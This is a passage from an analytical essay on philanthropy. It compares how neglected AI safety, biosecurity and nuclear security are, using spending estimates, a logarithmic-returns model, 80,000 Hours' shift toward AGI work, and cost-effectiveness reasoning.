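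| Assumption | AI safety | Biosecurity | Nuclear security | Most neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, with 10% of nuclear spending on target | $650 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | AI safety |
| 1% of nuclear spending on target | $650 million | $1 billion | $100 million | Nuclear security |
| 50% of nuclear spending on target | $650 million | $1 billion | $5 billion | AI safety |
| 1% of biosecurity spending on target | $650 million | $1.3 billion | $1 billion | AI safety |
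| 10% of biosecurity spending on target | $650 million | $13 billion | $1 billion | AI safety |
| 50% of biosecurity spending on target | $650 million | $65 billion | $1 billion | AI safety |
| Company safety teams added | About $710 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | AI safety |
| $2 billion of company spending added | $2.65 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Biosecurity and nuclear security, tied |

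Among the discounts, only cutting the nuclear share to 1% changes which field ranks as most neglected. Any share below 6.5% puts nuclear security first. The 10% is a guess, so 5% would be easy to defend, and someone who gave almost no credit for work on terrorism and nonproliferation might well choose an even lower share.

AI safety ranks as more neglected than biosecurity at all three biosecurity shares, because the gross total is so large. Biosecurity's share would have to be below 0.5% to reverse that order. Using the corrected worldwide total of about $80 billion raises the threshold to 0.8%, so at a 1% share the two fields are fairly close, with $800 million for biosecurity and $650 million for AI safety.

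Company spending on AI safety could also reverse the order. Estimates based on team sizes are too small to do so, but adding $350 million would bring AI safety level with the other two fields. That is four to seven times the team-based estimates, but less than 0.2% of an assumed $200 billion a year in AI investment. The $2 billion in the table is 1% of the same sum.

The ranking also depends on how grants are counted. Counting the full $1.8 billion that donors expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, instead of only the part that grantees will spend that year, would make AI safety the least neglected of the three fields.

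These choices did not affect which field ranked as most neglected when AI safety was smaller, although the discount was just as uncertain then. Even if only 1% of the $10 billion for nuclear risk had gone to relevant work in 2020, that $100 million would have been twice AI safety's $50 million. In 2016 it would have been 15 times as much as AI safety received.

Changes to several assumptions can cancel each other out. Even with $2 billion in company spending, AI safety would still be the most neglected field if half of nuclear security spending and a tenth of biosecurity spending reduced the risk of catastrophe. Counting only 1% of nuclear security spending, or $100 million, may also require counting AI safety spending more strictly. If only 10% of AI safety spending reduced the risk of catastrophe, its total would be $65 million, still less than the total for nuclear security.

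The reversals are also small by 80,000 Hours' standard. At 1%, nuclear security would be 6.5 times as neglected as AI safety, a difference of 1.6 points. Adding $2 billion in company spending would put AI safety 0.8 points behind the other two. Only the row that counts half of all biosecurity spending has a four-point gap, with AI safety 100 times as neglected as biosecurity.

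## Whether the more neglected field is the better use of the next dollar

A donor who ranks fields by neglectedness assumes that money does more good in fields that have received less of it. How much more depends on how quickly returns fall as a field grows, and the usual assumption is that progress rises with the logarithm of spending. If so, an extra dollar for AI safety does far less good now than it did in 2016, because the field has grown. Yet 80,000 Hours put more of its own effort into AI over the same period.

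### The logarithmic assumption

Let x be the world's total spending on a problem, and k a constant that is larger for problems that are more important or easier to solve. Then:

good done = k × ln(x)

good done by the next dollar = k / x

The second line is the derivative of the first. Each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to what the world already spends. In the three-factor formula, k corresponds to scale multiplied by solvability, and 1/x to neglectedness. That formula holds by definition, however returns behave. The logarithmic assumption adds that solvability stays constant as a field grows, which lets a donor compare a field's value before and after spending rises.

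The main argument for the assumption comes from Cotton-Barratt. He considers a field of many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with how useful their solutions would be. Suppose ten of the problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. The three groups then cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each group brings roughly the same benefit, so if people solve the easiest problems first, each equal gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

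Cotton-Barratt also tested a case in which researchers don't know how hard any problem is and work on all of them at once. He modeled 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. The rule therefore exaggerates the decline as a field runs out of problems. He doubts this matters much in practice, because work in a real field tends to open up new questions.

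According to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving also treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model. Two of the main publishers of neglectedness judgements therefore share an assumption based largely on a theoretical argument about fields in general.

### A tenfold rise in AI safety spending

On the logarithmic assumption, if AI safety spending rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. Spending actually rose about thirteenfold, from about $50 million in 2020 to about $650 million in 2026. On that assumption, a $1 million grant in 2026 achieves as much as about $77,000 would have in 2020.

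To cancel a tenfold rise in spending, k has to rise tenfold. Someone who used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% would have to raise that estimate to 10%. A higher estimate alone would not be enough for someone who started at 20%, because even 100% is only five times as high. The rest of the increase in k would have to come from better ways of reducing the risk, or from greater urgency.

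However, a field can lose most of its advantage and still be the best use of the next dollar. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The table divides each risk by the spending on that field, assuming the three problems are equally solvable, and scales the results so that biosecurity equals 1.

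| Field | Annual spending | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2020 | $50 million | 60 |
| AI safety, 2026 | $650 million | 4.6 |
| AI safety, 2026, with $2 billion of company spending | $2.65 billion | 1.1 |
| Biosecurity | $1 billion | 1 |
| Nuclear security | $1 billion | 0.03 |

On these figures, AI safety's lead over biosecurity has shrunk from very large to what 80,000 Hours would call close. If companies spend $2 billion a year on safety, the lead almost disappears. Modest differences in solvability could then determine which field is the better use of the next dollar.

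To rank first, nuclear security would have to be about 150 times as solvable as AI safety. Wiblin's 2017 solvability score for AI meant that doubling the field's resources would solve 1% of the problem, so doubling nuclear spending would have to solve more than 100% of its problem, which is impossible. But Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate of nuclear risk covers only a war from which civilisation never recovers. A donor who also gives substantial weight to the hundreds of millions of people a lesser nuclear war could kill would use a much larger number in its place.

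### Why 80,000 Hours moved further towards AI

80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on AI safety in 2017, and now puts the number at 1,100 or "a few thousand". If returns to labour are logarithmic, one more person now achieves between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as in 2017. The organisation still decided in 2025 to focus its proactive work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as people can. It kept its older articles online and continued to list jobs outside AI, but raised its bar for those listings and for new articles on other topics.

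This changed how 80,000 Hours spends its own time but not its top-ranked problem, which was already AI. The main reason, according to *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), is that AGI could arrive much sooner than most 80,000 Hours staff would have predicted five years earlier. The organization also argues that people can influence AGI most before laws and norms settle, that fairly little work has gone into reducing the risks, and that it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. Only the point about how little work has been done concerns neglectedness, and it was weaker in 2025 than in 2016.

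A shorter deadline can offset a large rise in spending. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that x should include all the money people will spend on a problem before they need the solution, not just what they spend now. If AI safety receives a steady $650 million a year, the total is $13 billion when the solution is needed in 20 years but $3.25 billion when it is needed in five, which makes the next dollar worth four times as much. If spending grows by 20% a year, the five-year total is only a twenty-fifth of the 20-year total. Someone who now expects AGI in five years instead of 20 could therefore think the next dollar more valuable than before, despite a tenfold rise in the annual budget.

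Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to compare work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years, which then meant by 2035, with work for a world where it arrives in the five decades after that. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied rough estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work for early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplied together, these make work for early arrival 3.3 times as valuable. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, it would be 15 times as valuable.

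The individual guesses behind those medians varied widely, and those for the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to reverse the answer. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, which makes the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

80,000 Hours has since become less confident about the date. It originally wrote of AGI "by 2030", but in early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. If spending stayed steady, moving the deadline from four years away to eight would halve the value of the next dollar. The surge of philanthropy that Berger expects would lower it further if the money arrived in time to be useful. A short deadline also reduces solvability, because it rules out some work, such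 as training people who will need ten years to become senior researchers.

In its careers guide, 80,000 Hours still uses neglectedness to compare problems within the field. It writes that AI risks have become less neglected and asks which obscure problem now resembles AI safety in 2015. It ranks the use of AI to concentrate power, which only tens of people work on, almost as high as loss of control of AI systems. It also suggests that the right person could achieve even more on the moral status of digital minds, which only a handful of people work on.

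### The case for moving towards the other two fields

80,000 Hours supplies part of this case. In its announcement, it concedes that non-AI problems will become more neglected because of its decision, and invites someone to found a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. Its careers guide ranks engineered pandemics nearly level with the two leading AI risks, and calls pandemic prevention unusually solvable because engineers can start now on sequencing waste water, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light.

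The guide compares about $1 billion for AI alignment and control with spending of up to $10 billion on the worst pandemics. If returns are logarithmic and the true pandemic figure is close to $10 billion, the two can nearly tie only if k is about ten times as large for pandemics. Since 80,000 Hours considers AI the greater risk, it could defend that ratio only by arguing that pandemics are far more solvable. If pandemic spending is instead $1 billion, as Lewis estimates, k would be about the same for both, which is easier to believe.

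In his biosecurity profile for 80,000 Hours, Lewis recommended in 2020 that donors and workers concerned with the long-term future put less money and work into biosecurity than into AI, though "not massively" less. He thought AI probably posed the greater overall risk. But biosecurity had more projects ready to start, and very few people in it treated the worst catastrophes as their top priority. He advised anyone especially suited to biosecurity to explore it before considering a move into AI. That advice is stronger now that AI safety has grown so much.

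For someone choosing a career, personal fit may well matter more than the difference in neglectedness. 80,000 Hours lets fit raise a problem's score by as much as four points, equivalent to a hundredfold difference in impact. On quality-adjusted spending in 2026, AI safety differed from biosecurity and nuclear security by at most half a point on neglectedness. Fit matters much less to donors, who can pay someone else to do the work.

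The argument for nuclear security relies more on timing and on the kind of work that has lost funding. In its guide for donors, Founders Pledge points out that private funding fell just as arms control was collapsing, Russia was at war in Ukraine and tension between the United States and China was rising. James Scouras, a former chief scientist in a US defence agency who reviewed the guide, adds that nobody has a workable plan for deterring two nuclear rivals of comparable strength at once. He wants both governments and philanthropists to pay for new thinking. This is a good case for funding a few analysts whom governments won't pay for, but a much weaker one for increasing the $10 billion that governments already spend.

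### When a larger budget makes the next dollar more useful

The logarithmic rule is least reliable for very small fields. Taken literally, it makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail at the beginning of a field as well as at the end. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but isn't sure, because early work also reveals whether a problem is more solvable than people thought. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation than across a whole field.

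AI safety may have gone through such a stage. Neel Nanda moved into the field after advice from 80,000 Hours, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, and has mentored many newer researchers. Beginners today can learn from people like him, but there were hardly any such people in 2014. If early researchers achieved less than the rule implies, growth has reduced the value of the next dollar by less than a factor of ten.

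Feng argues that neglectedness is a valid guide when benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria. Each net protects the people under it whether or not anyone buys another. When one project makes others more useful, returns may increase instead.

Pandemic defence is an example of the second kind. If each infected person infects three others, measures that reduce this to 1.5 only slow the outbreak, while further measures that bring it below one make the outbreak die out. The later spending could do more good than the earlier, even though the problem is less neglected by then.

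A donor can also try to redirect a large budget. Lewis describes three ways to add to existing biosecurity work. One is to fund the whole portfolio as it stands, which he calls "buying the index". Another is to complement it, by adapting existing programmes to the worst pandemics or persuading officials to give those pandemics more weight. The third is to do separate work that hardly overlaps with the biosecurity community's. He ranks complementing first and buying the index last, unless the index turns out to be very cheap. Biosecurity already has methods and institutions worth building on, and in his view AI risk had fewer of them.

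Moving 0.1% of the $27 billion US biodefence budget from irrelevant to relevant programmes would give the relevant ones another $27 million a year. If a $1 million campaign had a one in ten chance of achieving this for a single year, it would redirect $2.7 million on average. The numbers for the campaign are invented, but they show why a badly aimed budget can be an opportunity. In the logarithmic formula, a large budget counts only as a sign that others have taken the best projects. Lewis draws a similar conclusion about careers, arguing that a vaccine researcher is fairly easy to replace with another competent scientist, but that someone who decides how to divide a science budget and cares about the worst cases is harder to replace.

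The same reasoning applies to AI. If companies spend $200 billion a year on making AI more powerful, 0.1% of that is $200 million, nearly a third of the $650 million figure used above for AI safety. Donors don't set company budgets, though, so they would have to influence them through regulation or public pressure.

### Criticisms of neglectedness as a criterion

Oesterheld (2020) argues that it is difficult to estimate the value of the next dollar from a field's existing resources, because that requires knowing how quickly returns diminish.

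In 2021 Coefficient Giving modelled returns at GiveWell, which recommends mostly global health charities, by assuming that the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x^0.375 instead of 1/x, where x is the amount spent. Under this assumption, the value of the next dollar falls more slowly as spending grows.

| Rise in spending | Value of the next dollar, logarithmic | Value of the next dollar, GiveWell curve |
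|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 77% |
| 10 times | 10% | 42% |
| 13 times | 8% | 38% |
| 100 times | 1% | 18% |

If AI safety followed the GiveWell curve, the growth since 2020 would have cut the value of the next dollar by a little over 60%, and a 2.6-fold rise in estimated risk would offset that fall. Global health charities can repeat the same programme in many places, so their returns probably fall more slowly than those of a research field. Nobody has measured the curve for any of the three fields, and neglectedness scores calculated from 1/x depend heavily on its shape.

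Another criticism is that a low budget may reflect other people's good judgement. If all funders had the same values and knew the returns, they would move money until the next dollar did equal good in every field. Some fields would still have small budgets, but only because they offered fewer useful projects, so a donor would gain nothing by choosing them for being small. 80,000 Hours replies that society is far from efficient at doing good. It expects someone who cares about an issue ten times as much as the average person to achieve ten times as much, by their own values, by working on it. It also thinks most people greatly undervalue future generations.

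That reply is stronger when the other funders are governments than when they are donors with similar aims. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed 5.4 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. If it divides its money well, the next dollar does about as much good in either field, and the smaller biosecurity budget doesn't indicate a missed opportunity. A donor who shares its values and wants to favour biosecurity needs a reason to think Coefficient Giving has misjudged the balance. Nuclear security is different, because MacArthur left after a review of one narrow strategy and FTX's money disappeared for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk.

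Some critics also consider the three-factor formula redundant, because anyone who can estimate all three factors has in effect estimated the good done by the next dollar, and might as well do so directly. But the factors can be easier to estimate than the total. Most people would struggle to guess what $1,000 would do for AI safety, but they could form some view of what doubling the number of researchers would do, and could look up how many there are.

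### Costing specific projects instead

The direct alternative is to estimate what a particular project would achieve for its cost. 80,000 Hours thinks this is sensible where data exist, but extremely hard for political advocacy, original research and fields without well-studied interventions. Much of the work in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear security falls into one of those categories.

Ruhl's Founders Pledge guide includes cost-effectiveness and break-even analyses for nuclear war. A break-even analysis estimates how much a project would have to reduce a risk to match the donor's next-best option. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that the donor could otherwise save a life for $5,000. The expected toll is a million deaths a year. A $10 million project would break even if it saved 2,000 lives on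 average, which means cutting one year's risk by 0.2%, from 1% to 0.998%.

This calculation doesn't use the field's total budget, so arguments over gross and quality-adjusted spending don't affect it. It does depend on the probability of war. Ruhl combines published estimates to get just under 1% a year, but quotes a range of 0.1% to 10% from Martin Hellman, a researcher who reasons from past crises. The project in the example would have to cut the risk by 2% at the low end of that range and by 0.02% at the high end.

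The effect of the project is harder still to estimate. Ruhl writes that specialists disagree even about whether a country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first would help. They have almost no way to test their theories because there is so little experience of nuclear war. A project that a cost estimate assumes will reduce the risk by 0.2% may actually increase it.

Because of this uncertainty, Ruhl advises donors to look for features that should make a grant more effective, even if nobody can say by how much. He recommends concentrating on the largest wars, spreading money across different approaches, influencing government budgets and choosing neglected strategies. He therefore still considers neglectedness, but among strategies within nuclear security. Scouras similarly complains in his review that the United States and its allies have relied on deterrence and done too little to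 prepare for its failure. A donor can act on this criticism without knowing whether the whole field receives $1 billion or $10 billion.
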